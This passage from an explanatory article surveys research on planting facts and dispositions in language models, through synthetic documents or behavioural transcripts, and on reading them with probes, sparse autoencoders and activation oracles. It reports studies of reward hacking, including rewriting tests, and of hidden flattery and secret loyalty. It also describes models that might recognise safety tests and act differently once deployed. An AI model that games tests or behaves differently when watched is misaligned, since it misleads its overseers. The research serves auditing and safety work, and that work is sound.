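# Planting Self-Knowledge and Models of People in Language Models: Descriptive Text versus Trained Behavior

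## Two ways to plant knowledge, and why researchers plant it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. In doing so, it picks up information about the world, the people who write to it and AI systems like itself. This information is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can also add information deliberately, either by training the model further on text that states the information or by training it on behavior that makes sense only if the information is true.

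Two hypothetical copies of one chat assistant are trained on different data. Model A trains on documents, such as invented news stories, market reports and support manuals, in which the people who use the assistant are women. No document shows the assistant answering anyone. Model B trains on questions and answers. When a user asks how much iron to take each day, the assistant recommends 18 milligrams, the usual figure for women between 19 and 50; most men need 8. Another user asks how to dress for an important event, and again the answer suits a woman. No text in Model B's training data states the user's gender. Both models are simplifications, but *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a real model much like Model B, and the iron figures come from the paper's data.

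Training rewards different outputs in the two models. Model A's error falls when it gives more probability to sentences about its female users, and nothing in the documents directly addresses what it should recommend about iron. To use the planted fact in an answer, the model has to connect it with the question without any of the documents in its context. Model B's error falls when it gives more probability to "18 milligrams". An internal variable representing "this user is a woman" would improve hundreds of such answers at once, so training could well produce one. It could instead produce separate habits, one for iron and another for clothes, with no common component that a researcher could identify. So it takes experiments to find out whether Model A ever acts on what it has read, and whether anything inside Model B represents its users as women.

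Model A is a case of descriptive implanting, which trains a model on text that states a fact or describes a disposition without showing the behavior. Some researchers call this the declarative route. Model B is a case of behavioral implanting, which trains a model on examples of behavior that fit a fact or disposition the examples never state. A common method for descriptive implanting is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), in which another language model writes many thousands of documents about the planted content and the target model trains on them as if they were ordinary web text. Behavioral implanting is commonly done by transcript distillation (TD), in which the target model trains on chat transcripts where an assistant shows the desired behavior.

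### Why anyone plants it

Nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary language model has learned, so it is hard to check whether a method for reading models gives correct results. Researchers therefore train a model to have a known property and test whether the method finds it. Such a model is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 model organisms with 14 different hidden behaviors, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country. They then measured how often an automated investigator with various tools could identify the behavior.

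Knowledge about people is of special interest because some designers would prefer AI systems to have little of it. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) make the case for this in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They imagine an advanced system that designs a city's transit network. If the system has no model of human judgment, a plan that looks good to its auditors probably is good. If it does have one, the plan may look good partly because the system has learned how to win approval. The auditors' verdict is then weaker evidence, because it is no longer independent of the system. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a faulty system can do more damage when it can predict people's mistakes and the loopholes they will overlook. They concede that a system that knows little about people is hard to build, because it is unclear how to specify useful tasks without drawing on human preferences, and even abstract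 puzzles contain some information about their designers.

A similar worry applies to a system's knowledge of itself. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) calls a model situationally aware if it knows how developers build and test models like it, can recognize which stage of that process it is in, and can apply this knowledge to itself. Such a model could recognize a safety test, behave well during it, and behave differently once in use.

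Deleting the relevant text before training may not be enough to build a model without such knowledge. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to predict distances between a place known only as "City 50337" and cities at least 2,000 kilometers away from it. The model could then, though not reliably, identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its food, although no single training document contained that information. This is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses or infers information that is spread across its training data and absent from the prompt. A model could similarly infer something about its users from replies that suit them but don't describe them. A filter for explicit statements about users would therefore catch the documents that Model A trained on but none of Model B's data.

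A designer who wants to claim that a model lacks knowledge of people therefore has to look inside it, and an empty result is ambiguous because the knowledge may be absent or may be present in a form that the method cannot detect. Planted models help to separate these possibilities because they can serve as positive controls, cases where researchers know that the knowledge is present. An empty result on a new model is some evidence of absence if the method finds the planted gender in nine controls out of ten, but almost none if it finds it in one out of ten. That share is the method's sensitivity, and it is the main quantity needed to calculate how much evidence a failed search provides.

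All of this assumes that planted models resemble the models people want to search. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that training aimed only at installing a behavior can damage the model's other abilities, and that findings about a damaged model may not carry over to healthy ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) raises the related concern that some ways of training may embed a behavior in a form that is unrealistically easy to read. If a method finds the fact in every copy of Model A but in no copy of Model B, anyone who tested it only on Model A would trust it far too much.

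### Content and form

Experiments with planted knowledge differ in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is what researchers plant, which can be a fact or a disposition. A planted fact, such as that the model's users are women, is true or false regardless of what the model does. A disposition is a tendency in the model's behavior, such as flattering its users. The second is the form of the training, which can be description or demonstration.

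Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, used both forms in a single training set. Their demonstrations were chats in which the assistant refused to help with bodily complaints, such as an infected ear, but gave advice about objects such as broken chairs. Their descriptions were statements that the assistant should answer questions about certain other body parts, which never came up in the chats. Both forms concern the assistant's disposition to help or refuse, and they conflict on those other body parts, where following the pattern in the chats would mean refusing.

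Researchers have planted both facts and dispositions by both description and demonstration, although people normally state a fact and show a habit. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted facts by description. For each fact, they wrote a detailed account of a world in which it was true, such as one where bakers set the oven to 450°F instead of 350°F, and then had a language model turn that account into 40,000 documents of many kinds. Treutlein and colleagues planted a fact, the identity of City 50337, by demonstration, using examples that never state it.

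To plant a disposition, Berglund and colleagues used descriptions such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". The training data contained no replies by Pangolin, and they tested whether the model would answer in German when a prompt called for Pangolin's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of their 14 dispositions in both forms, using a separate version of the model for each. One version trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other trained on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which testers had observed the behavior.

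| Content | By description | By demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Slocum and colleagues: documents from a world where cakes bake at 450°F. Model A belongs here. | Treutlein and colleagues: distances that fit only if City 50337 is Paris. Model B belongs here, if it has inferred its users' gender. |
| A disposition | Berglund and colleagues: statements that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German. | Sheshadri and colleagues: chats in which the assistant flatters the user. |

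Model B's placement is conditional because its examples directly demonstrate a disposition, to answer as one would answer a woman, and only imply a fact about the user. If training produced only a collection of habits, Model B belongs in the bottom row, whatever its makers intended. The distinction between the columns is not always sharp either. Every distance in the City 50337 data is itself a statement of fact, and the data counts as a demonstration because none of these statements is the planted one. Conversely, Szablewski and colleagues used SDF documents that convey the behavior indirectly, through news articles, advertisements and résumés, and such documents are some way from plain description.

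Keeping content and form apart matters most when comparing results. If a method detects a fact planted with documents but misses a disposition planted with transcripts, the cause could be the content, the form or both. A comparison within one row of the table avoids this problem, as long as the models also show the behavior about equally often, because a very frequent behavior is easier to find by any method. Szablewski and colleagues tried to satisfy both conditions. They planted three harmless quirks, one of which was a set of false facts about baking. They planted each quirk in several ways, including with documents and with transcripts, and tuned the training so that the models had similar expression rates, meaning the share of relevant prompts on which a model shows the planted behavior.

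### How training changes a model, and how researchers read the result

Fine-tuning is further training of an already capable model on a smaller and more selective set of examples. It works the same way as the original training. The model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. SDF measures error on the text of the documents, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues, in their transcript training, measured it only on the assistant's messages.

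Many planted models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A layer that originally multiplied by a matrix W now multiplies by W + s·UV, where U is tall and thin, V is short and wide, and s is a fixed scale. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it contains 16 million numbers, while U and V for a rank-16 correction contain only 128,000 in total. Because the correction stays separate, researchers can also scale it down. Wang and colleagues multiply it by a factor between 0 and 1 to get models between the original and the fully trained version.

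The reading methods work mostly on activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes a particular input. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token has its own list of these numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes the stream as a shared communication channel between the parts of the network. Activations change with the prompt while the weights stay fixed, so a fact stored in the weights may not show up in the activations if the prompt gives the model no reason to use it.

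A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. It computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, where h is the list of activations. A researcher fits w and b on labeled examples, and so must decide in advance what to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how such work between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, and it urges care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone. A model can carry information that it never uses. Model B is also harder to probe because a classifier needs contrasting examples and all of Model B's users are women. The labeled examples have to come from elsewhere, such as passages about women and passages about men.

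Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a small two-layer network that learns to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, usually called features. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. The dictionary is large because of the hypothesis, explained in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions as long as few of them are active at once.

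An auditor of Model B might look through such a dictionary for a feature about women that is active where the prompt gives no reason for it. Looking for planted content without labeled examples of it is called a feature search. It can fail for reasons that have little to do with the model. Sharkey and colleagues report that the dictionary often has no small set of features that matches the concept a researcher cares about. Even where labels are available, SAEs offer no clear advantage. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently outperform simple linear methods on probing tasks.

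At its last layer, a model converts the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion at an earlier layer, producing a ranked list of the tokens the model favors at that point. The method relies on the idea that a transformer refines its output step by step, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls fundamental to the field. If "woman" ranks high while Model B is answering a question about desk posture, that is some evidence of the planted fact. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, corrects for how representations change from layer to layer.

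A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations while the model is writing, to change what it writes. Researchers usually obtain one by averaging the activations on each of two contrasting sets of prompts, such as prompts with honest and with dishonest answers, and subtracting one average from the other. Steering can also help reveal what fine-tuning planted. If a researcher steers the model strongly enough along a direction that fine-tuning introduced, the planted content may appear in text about something else.

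An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to answer questions, in words, about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) add the activations to the oracle's own residual stream at a few placeholder tokens, which are followed by an ordinary question. They trained their oracles on about a million examples, none from a fine-tuned model, so the oracles can answer correctly about planted content only if their skill generalizes. Oracles are tricky to evaluate because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, they may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. This matters less when the text doesn't reveal the answer, as with Model B and the question about posture.

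Model diffing compares the internals of a fine-tuned model with those of the model it came from. In a simple version, researchers run both on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. They can then examine the difference with a logit lens, query an activation oracle about it, or use it as a steering vector. For Model B, the subtraction would remove much of what the two models have in common and leave what training on women's answers changed. Szablewski and colleagues generally got their strongest results this way, but note that many frontier models have no natural reference model to subtract.

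## Training on descriptions: from stated facts to behavior

SDF, which would supply Model A's training data, is now a fairly standard procedure, and there is good evidence about which of its steps matter. It is less clear when a model will act on the information in its training documents.

### Making the documents

Slocum and colleagues use the term "universe context" for their description of the world in which a planted claim is true. The description runs to several paragraphs and includes background, supporting reasons and consequences, because a writer given only the claim might fill in these details differently in every document. If the claim were that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, for example, the writer might change the length of the year in one document and keep it the same in another.

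A language model then uses this description to list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, generate ideas for particular documents of each type, and write them out in full. Finally, it critiques and revises them. For Model A, one type might be a market report, and one document of that type might cover how the assistant's subscribers spend their evenings. The usual set is 40,000 documents averaging about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. Generating the documents cost Slocum and colleagues roughly $80 per planted fact with one small commercial model and $16 with another.

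Before training, the researchers put the same short tag in front of every synthetic document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compute the training loss on all of the text except the tag. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the planted fact in answer to unrelated questions.

The change to the weights can be very small. Slocum and colleagues normally use a LoRA correction of rank 64. With rank 1, where U is a single column and V a single row, one pass over the documents is much less effective, but ten passes restore strong belief in the planted fact.

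### What makes the documents work

To find out which qualities of a training document matter most, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contradicted the universe context in places, supported the claim only vaguely and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had a model repair one kind of fault at a time. Removing the contradictions and stating the content more directly both helped a great deal. Making the documents look realistic helped much less.

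Apparent authority made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their finished documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or missing, and training on each version instilled belief in the fact equally well. Replacing technical language with lay terms lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

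Models can still learn which sources to trust. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. The data also included unsourced descriptions, which agreed with one outlet more often than the other. When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model gave TechNews's version for 92% of the chatbots that had no unsourced description. The source probably mattered here because the training data contained evidence of which outlet was right, whereas a famous name in a synthetic document doesn't help the model predict anything else it trains on.

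The variety of the training documents affects how well a model can use a planted fact. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts produced them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as models trained on more varied documents when asked directly about the fact, but much worse when they had to use it to reason about something else, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Testing a model only with direct questions could therefore miss how shallow the implant is.

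A model usually comes to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims need more. For a plausible claim, repeated training on a smaller set works well. For one claim that contradicts basic knowledge, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same amount of training, lowered the rate of belief from 80% to 50%. The best predictor of belief that Slocum and colleagues found was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training, which explained around 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. Model A's fact, that its users are women, should be easy to plant by this standard because it contradicts no basic knowledge.

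They also planted facts with chats instead of documents. In one chat, the assistant tells someone designing a baking course that professionals use 450°F. The chats worked as well as documents when the training loss included both sides of the conversation, and less well when it included only the assistant's messages. These chats still state the planted fact, so they are a form of descriptive implanting.

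### Early tests: chatbots known only from text

A model may repeat a planted fact, or even reason with it, without changing its behavior. Berglund and colleagues studied this in 2023 with Pangolin and six other invented chatbots, each with one task, such as replying to a country's name with its calling code. The largest model they tested was GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

Berglund and colleagues first trained the model on 300 identical copies of each description. When a prompt then named a chatbot and asked for its reply, the model did the right task at most 6% of the time, averaged over the seven chatbots. The untrained model scored 2%, and they attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. Accuracy rose to 17% when they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, some quite loose, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". The paraphrases helped even without demonstrations of other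 chatbots' tasks, which didn't help on their own.

A harder version required the model to combine two facts. Some training documents stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and others stated that Pangolin answers in German, but no document contained both facts. The prompt then asked for a reply from "Latent's AI assistant". The best model, a LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, scored 9% on average, although GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time with one wording of the prompt.

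Larger models did better at both versions. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly in response to a new prompt, but could not act on them. Later work has repeatedly found the same gap.

Descriptions that rarely affect behavior can still matter if more training follows. Berglund and colleagues further trained a LLaMA model, already trained on documents about the chatbots, with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The prompt asked for a film review by Pangolin. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and any answer in German earned 10, though the prompt didn't mention German. After 500 steps, the model answered in German 88% of the time. A control model trained on all the same documents except those about Pangolin never learned to earn the larger reward.

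Meinke and Evans measured how far statements that call for medical advice can shift a model whose training chats always refuse it. They compared a model M, trained on both, with a model D, trained only on the chats. For a question x, the effect of the statements is

s · [ log( p_M(Sure | x) / p_M(Sorry | x) ) − log( p_D(Sure | x) / p_D(Sorry | x) ) ]

where "Sure" and "Sorry" are the words that begin an answer or a refusal, and s is +1 if the statement calls for advice and −1 if it calls for refusal. A positive value means that the model moved in the direction described.

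The average over 20 runs was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.36. That multiplies the odds of the described response by about 1.8. Since model D began its answer to a medical question with "Sure" only about 1% of the time, model M would still nearly always refuse. Meinke and Evans describe the change as from 1% to 3%, although the formula gives slightly under 2% if the starting rate is exactly 1%.

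To test the role of model size, Meinke and Evans used a task that didn't need a chat model. They trained GPT-3 models on short profiles of teachers. In the profiles, 80% of teachers in European countries were men and 80% in African countries were women, or the reverse. Statements then described a country missing from the profiles as an exception, for instance that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. A model might make "female" more likely after "Italy" merely because the two words had appeared together, so they also ran versions that made such word matching harder. The table gives the effect of the statements, in the same units as before, for models of four sizes.

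| Version of the test | 330 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements and test name the same country | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Test names the capital city instead | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Statements name only the country's large cities | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Statements avoid the words "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

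Every value is positive, so matching words can't fully explain the effect. But a model about 500 times larger showed an effect less than twice as large. When the data also included statements that agreed with the profiles, which gave the model evidence that such statements are reliable, the growth almost disappeared, with an effect of 0.61 for the smallest model and 0.64 for the largest. Berglund and colleagues may have seen a stronger benefit from size because nothing in their data contradicted the descriptions.

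Both studies used small sets of short statements. Their weak effects leave open what tens of thousands of varied documents could do.

### Descriptions of AI that change AI behavior

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported a much larger-scale test at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the task, such as rewriting the test that is supposed to check one's code. They generated one set of documents in which Claude, Anthropic's model, often does this, and another in which it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking at length without giving an example, and used related vocabulary about equally often. Any difference between models trained on the two sets should therefore come from what the documents claimed about Claude.

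The largest model hacked 4.7% of a set of office-style tasks before this training. It hacked 9.1% after training on documents saying that Claude reward hacks, and 3.5% after training on documents saying the opposite. For a separate Haiku model, one of Anthropic's small models, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set of documents and fell to 2.9% with the second. Two smaller models each followed this pattern for only one of the two sets. The models' private reasoning changed more consistently. After training on the documents about a reward-hacking Claude, all of them reasoned more often about how to maximize reward, and larger models showed larger increases.

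These effects mostly faded under post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Every realistic version of post-training removed the increase in attempts to overwrite tests and nearly all of the increase in deception. Some milder effects survived, more often after reinforcement learning than after supervised training on examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, while supervised training uses someone else's. They also found that faded effects could return. Some models showed almost no reward-seeking after supervised training, but when these models were later trained in an environment that rewarded hacking, those previously trained on text about a reward-hacking Claude sought reward much more often than the others. As with Pangolin, the description had the most effect once further training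 rewarded the behavior.

Documents might have a more lasting effect if a model is trained on them from the start. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of them, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems choosing between a safe and a harmful action. They then tested each model with two-option questions about similar choices. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Adding documents in which the AI chooses the harmful action raised this to 51%, and adding documents in which it chooses the safe one lowered it to 9%. Filtering out most existing discussion of AI lowered it only to 31%.

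The fall to 9% is by far the largest effect in any of these studies, but the documents closely matched the test questions. Tice and colleagues wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question in that set, and each described an AI making the relevant choice and why it rejected the alternative. These documents are closer to demonstrations than anything in Hu and colleagues' data, even though the choices appear in stories and news reports instead of the model's own replies. On a second set of questions, for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents, the safe documents still reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6%, while the harmful documents had no effect.

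After identical post-training, and when prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on safe documents chose harm 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on harmful documents also behaved better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

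OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents in a more realistic setting. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of them, then gave it supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic chat tests, safe and harmful documents mostly led to similar scores, at or above those of a model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, all three had similar average scores.

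OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents may make AI safety more prominent in the model, regardless of what the AI in them chooses. If so, some of the apparent effect of a claim comes from its topic, and experimenters need control documents that make the opposite claim about the same topic. The post covers one dataset and one kind of model, without the safety training that a released model would get, so it doesn't rule out a more lasting effect from other documents.

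### Reciting a description without acting on it

A description can also keep affecting what a model says after it has stopped affecting what the model does. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) showed this with an invented job in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of one set or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments where the charter and the price led to the same choice, and tested it on assignments where they conflicted.

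At first, the models acted on the motive they had read about. Those that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and those that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, changed to favor the other motive. Charter-following fell to 13%, and profit-seeking to 46%. But when asked about the charter in ordinary conversation, the model that now rarely followed it recited and endorsed it about as often as the model that still did.

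In another of their experiments, every fine-tuning example followed the charter but used only five of its seven clauses. On the other two, which were covered only in the documents used for training, the model chose correctly 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't been trained on documents about the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. But the documents contained many worked examples of dispatchers applying the rules. When the researchers replaced the examples for those two clauses with an equal amount of general description, the benefit shrank in both models, so part of it had come from written demonstrations.

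The result also depended on how the model learned the job. With supervised examples, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points in one model. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. A version that reasoned in writing before choosing sometimes quoted phrases from the charter that it could only have seen in the documents, but still picked the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. They ran most conditions only once, and they expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

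The same problem occurs when researchers plant facts for safety tests. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe models that recalled a planted fact well when asked directly, but showed no sign of it in their reasoning or actions during the actual test. They call this a saliency problem, meaning that the model has learned the fact but the situation doesn't prompt the model to use it. For example, a model might learn that European regulators prefer defensive programming but never apply this when asked to restructure software.

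Several of their remedies remove precautions from the standard recipe. They dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages too, because both keep the fact out of unrelated contexts, and the test may look unrelated to the model. Writing documents about the exact kind of task in the test also helped. Putting the test's own prompts in front of the training documents helped most, although it made some models write like web pages and made them worse assistants. Training on documents alone also caused up to 10% of one model's answers to trail off into gibberish and lowered scores on general benchmarks.

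This makes it harder to build a Model A as a positive control. A model trained on general documents may never recommend 18 milligrams of iron. Using documents about women asking about supplements makes that recommendation more likely, but those documents are much closer to Model B's data.

### One model for many facts

Standard SDF needs new documents and a new training run for every fact or set of facts it plants. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to replace these with a single run. They wrote documents about thousands of false facts and put each document after a prompt that stated its fact inside a special tag. They computed the training loss only on the document, so the model learned to write as if whatever was in the tag were true. They could then put a new fact in the tag and use the model as an ordinary assistant. They included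 some true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to associate the tag with falsehood. They also included ordinary questions with the tag missing, empty or irrelevant, so that the model would otherwise behave as before.

A model can go along with a prompt without treating its content as knowledge. To exclude such cases, Sutradhar and Roger's belief rate counts an answer only if it fits the fact and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning mentions the prompt as the source. On simple questions about new facts, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.09 before training. It often went along with a fact in the tag, but nearly always noted where the fact came from. The model scored 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

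For most kinds of fact, the method did almost as well as ordinary SDF on questions about the fact's consequences. It did worse on practical tasks such as debugging code, where the model cited the prompt more often, and when a user insisted that the fact was wrong. It also did worse on facts about events after the model's original training, because the model had no knowledge of its own to draw on and credited the prompt. But the method largely preserved the model's ability to tell real places and things from invented ones, which ordinary SDF damaged.

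Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to penalize any mention of the tag. This brought the belief rate level with ordinary SDF on some tests. But it also trained the model directly against the measure, and a model can learn to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before. They therefore checked the activations with a Jacobian lens and counted how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" ranked high while the model answered. Such words often ranked high in the original model when it dealt with a false fact. In the trained models, they ranked high about as rarely for false facts as for true ones.

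For facts about the model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested, Sutradhar and Roger measured only behavior and make no claim about belief. In early trials with such facts, the tag did not clearly help more than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt, the standing instructions given to an assistant before a conversation. A statement about who uses the assistant is also about the model's situation. If a model with "your users are women" in its tag recommends 18 milligrams of iron, it may have treated the statement as a fact about its users or as an instruction to answer that way.

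## Training on behavior: from examples to unstated self-knowledge

Behavioral implanting has the reverse of SDF's problem. The model reliably learns the behavior, because training rewards it directly. It is less certain that the model also learns the fact or disposition that would explain the behavior, or can put it into words.

### One hidden value behind many answers

Suppose the training data consists of n questions x₁, …, xₙ with answers y₁, …, yₙ. Fine-tuning lowers the average loss

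L = −(1/n) · [ log p(y₁ | x₁) + … + log p(yₙ | xₙ) ]

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the training answer. Suppose also that every answer depends on its question and on one hidden value z, which is the same throughout and which no example states. In the City 50337 data, z is the identity of the city. As with the users' gender in Model B, encoding z improves every term of the sum, while memorizing an answer improves only one.

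In a simple example, each of 1,000 training questions offers a choice between a sure payment, such as $50, and a gamble worth the same on average, such as a coin flip for $100. The training answer is always the gamble. Let the model's log-odds of choosing the gamble on question i be r + rᵢ, where r affects every question and rᵢ affects only question i. All these numbers start at zero, so the model takes each gamble half the time and the average loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Raising r to 3 raises the probability of choosing each gamble to 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%, and lowers the average loss to about 0.05. Without r, getting the same result would require raising all 1,000 values of rᵢ.

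Plain gradient descent changes each number in proportion to how steeply the loss falls as that number rises. At the start, the slopes are

∂L/∂r = −(1/n) · Σ (1 − pᵢ) = −0.5

∂L/∂rᵢ = −(1 − pᵢ)/n = −0.0005

where pᵢ is the probability of taking gamble i. The first step therefore changes r 1,000 times as much as any rᵢ. Optimizers that rescale their steps give a different ratio, but only r helps with a gamble that the model has never seen.

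None of this settles whether r stands for a general taste for risk or a rule such as "choose the larger prize". Both fit every training example, so the loss can't distinguish between them, but only a taste for risk could lead the model to call itself a risk-taker. What the model learned before fine-tuning may make the general taste more likely. Its earlier training data included a great deal of text about reckless and cautious people, so it probably already represents risk-taking in a way that affects both choices and words. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that fine-tuning often just pushes a model toward an existing concept of this kind.

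### Hidden cities, coins and functions

*Connecting the Dots* tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learn such hidden values. It used five tasks, including the City 50337 experiment. In each, the researchers fine-tuned a model on examples that depended on z, then asked it a different kind of question that it could answer well only if it had learned z. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5.

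| Task | A training example gives | Hidden value | What the model could state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance or direction between an unnamed city and a known one | Which city it is | The right city 56% of the time, without a list of options |
| Coins | The result of one flip | How biased the coin is | Which way a coin leaned, but not whether a coin was biased or fair |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a meaningless name | The function's definition | Correct Python code for most of the simple functions |
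| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions are in use | The right pair more often than the baseline, but still poorly |
| Parity | Whether a sum of several variables is odd or even | Whether each variable is 0 or 1 | The right values with 80% probability on average |

These scores need a baseline, because a model might say "Paris" about any hidden city. Untrained models were a poor comparison for open questions, since they often refused to answer. Treutlein and colleagues therefore measured how often the trained model gave the same answer when asked about a different hidden city or function. The models beat the baselines on all five tasks, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on each of the four tasks where the researchers trained both.

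The models seem to have worked out the hidden values during training rather than while answering. When the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 without this training and allowed no written reasoning, it did worse than the trained models on every task, and no better than the baseline on three. A model that can't infer a hidden value from examples in its prompt is unlikely to infer it by recalling those examples while answering.

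The coin experiment shows that a model can hold information that its answers don't reveal. Each training example contained a single flip, and telling a 70%-heads coin from an 80%-heads coin with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. When asked which of these figures was right, every model preferred 80%, including those trained on the 70% coin. But models trained on the 80% coin gave that answer a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did. The researchers could identify the training coin from these probabilities alone for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

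Prior knowledge could also get in the way. The five hidden cities were all large and famous because GPT-3.5 tended to replace less famous ones with better-known neighbors. It took Ankara for Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to other places in Turkey. Among functions, the model could handle an unusual constant, as in x + 883, but struggled with formulas that combined multiplication and addition. Some of the weakest results came from the mixture task, where the data contained no name for the hidden value. A disposition is similar, since a set of risky choices contains no label for the tendency behind them.

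### Models that describe their own training

In January 2025, Betley, Bao and colleagues tested in *Tell me about yourself* whether a model could infer something about itself, as models had inferred a fact about the world in the City 50337 experiment. They were looking for behavioral self-awareness, a model's ability to describe a behavior that it was trained to show but never to describe. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats behavioral self-awareness and the City 50337 result as the same kind of inference, in which a model finds a pattern common to many training examples.

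Betley and colleagues trained models on three behaviors. The first was making risky economic decisions, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller guaranteed one. Neither option was labeled as risky in the training examples. The second was writing insecure code. The third was playing Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get its conversation partner to say a particular word. The model wins only if it never says the word itself and the partner can't guess the word afterwards.

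The researchers then asked the models about themselves, with no examples of the behavior in the prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes a model trained on risky choices, which described its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries as "Risk-seeking". Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) write in *Self-Interpretability* that the models reported their new tendencies with significant accuracy.

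In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated all three experiments on open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters. They asked several questions about each behavior and measured the share of answers that described it correctly. They also compared LoRA corrections in every layer with a single rank-1 correction in one layer.

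| Trained behavior | One of the questions | Corrections in all layers | One rank-1 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
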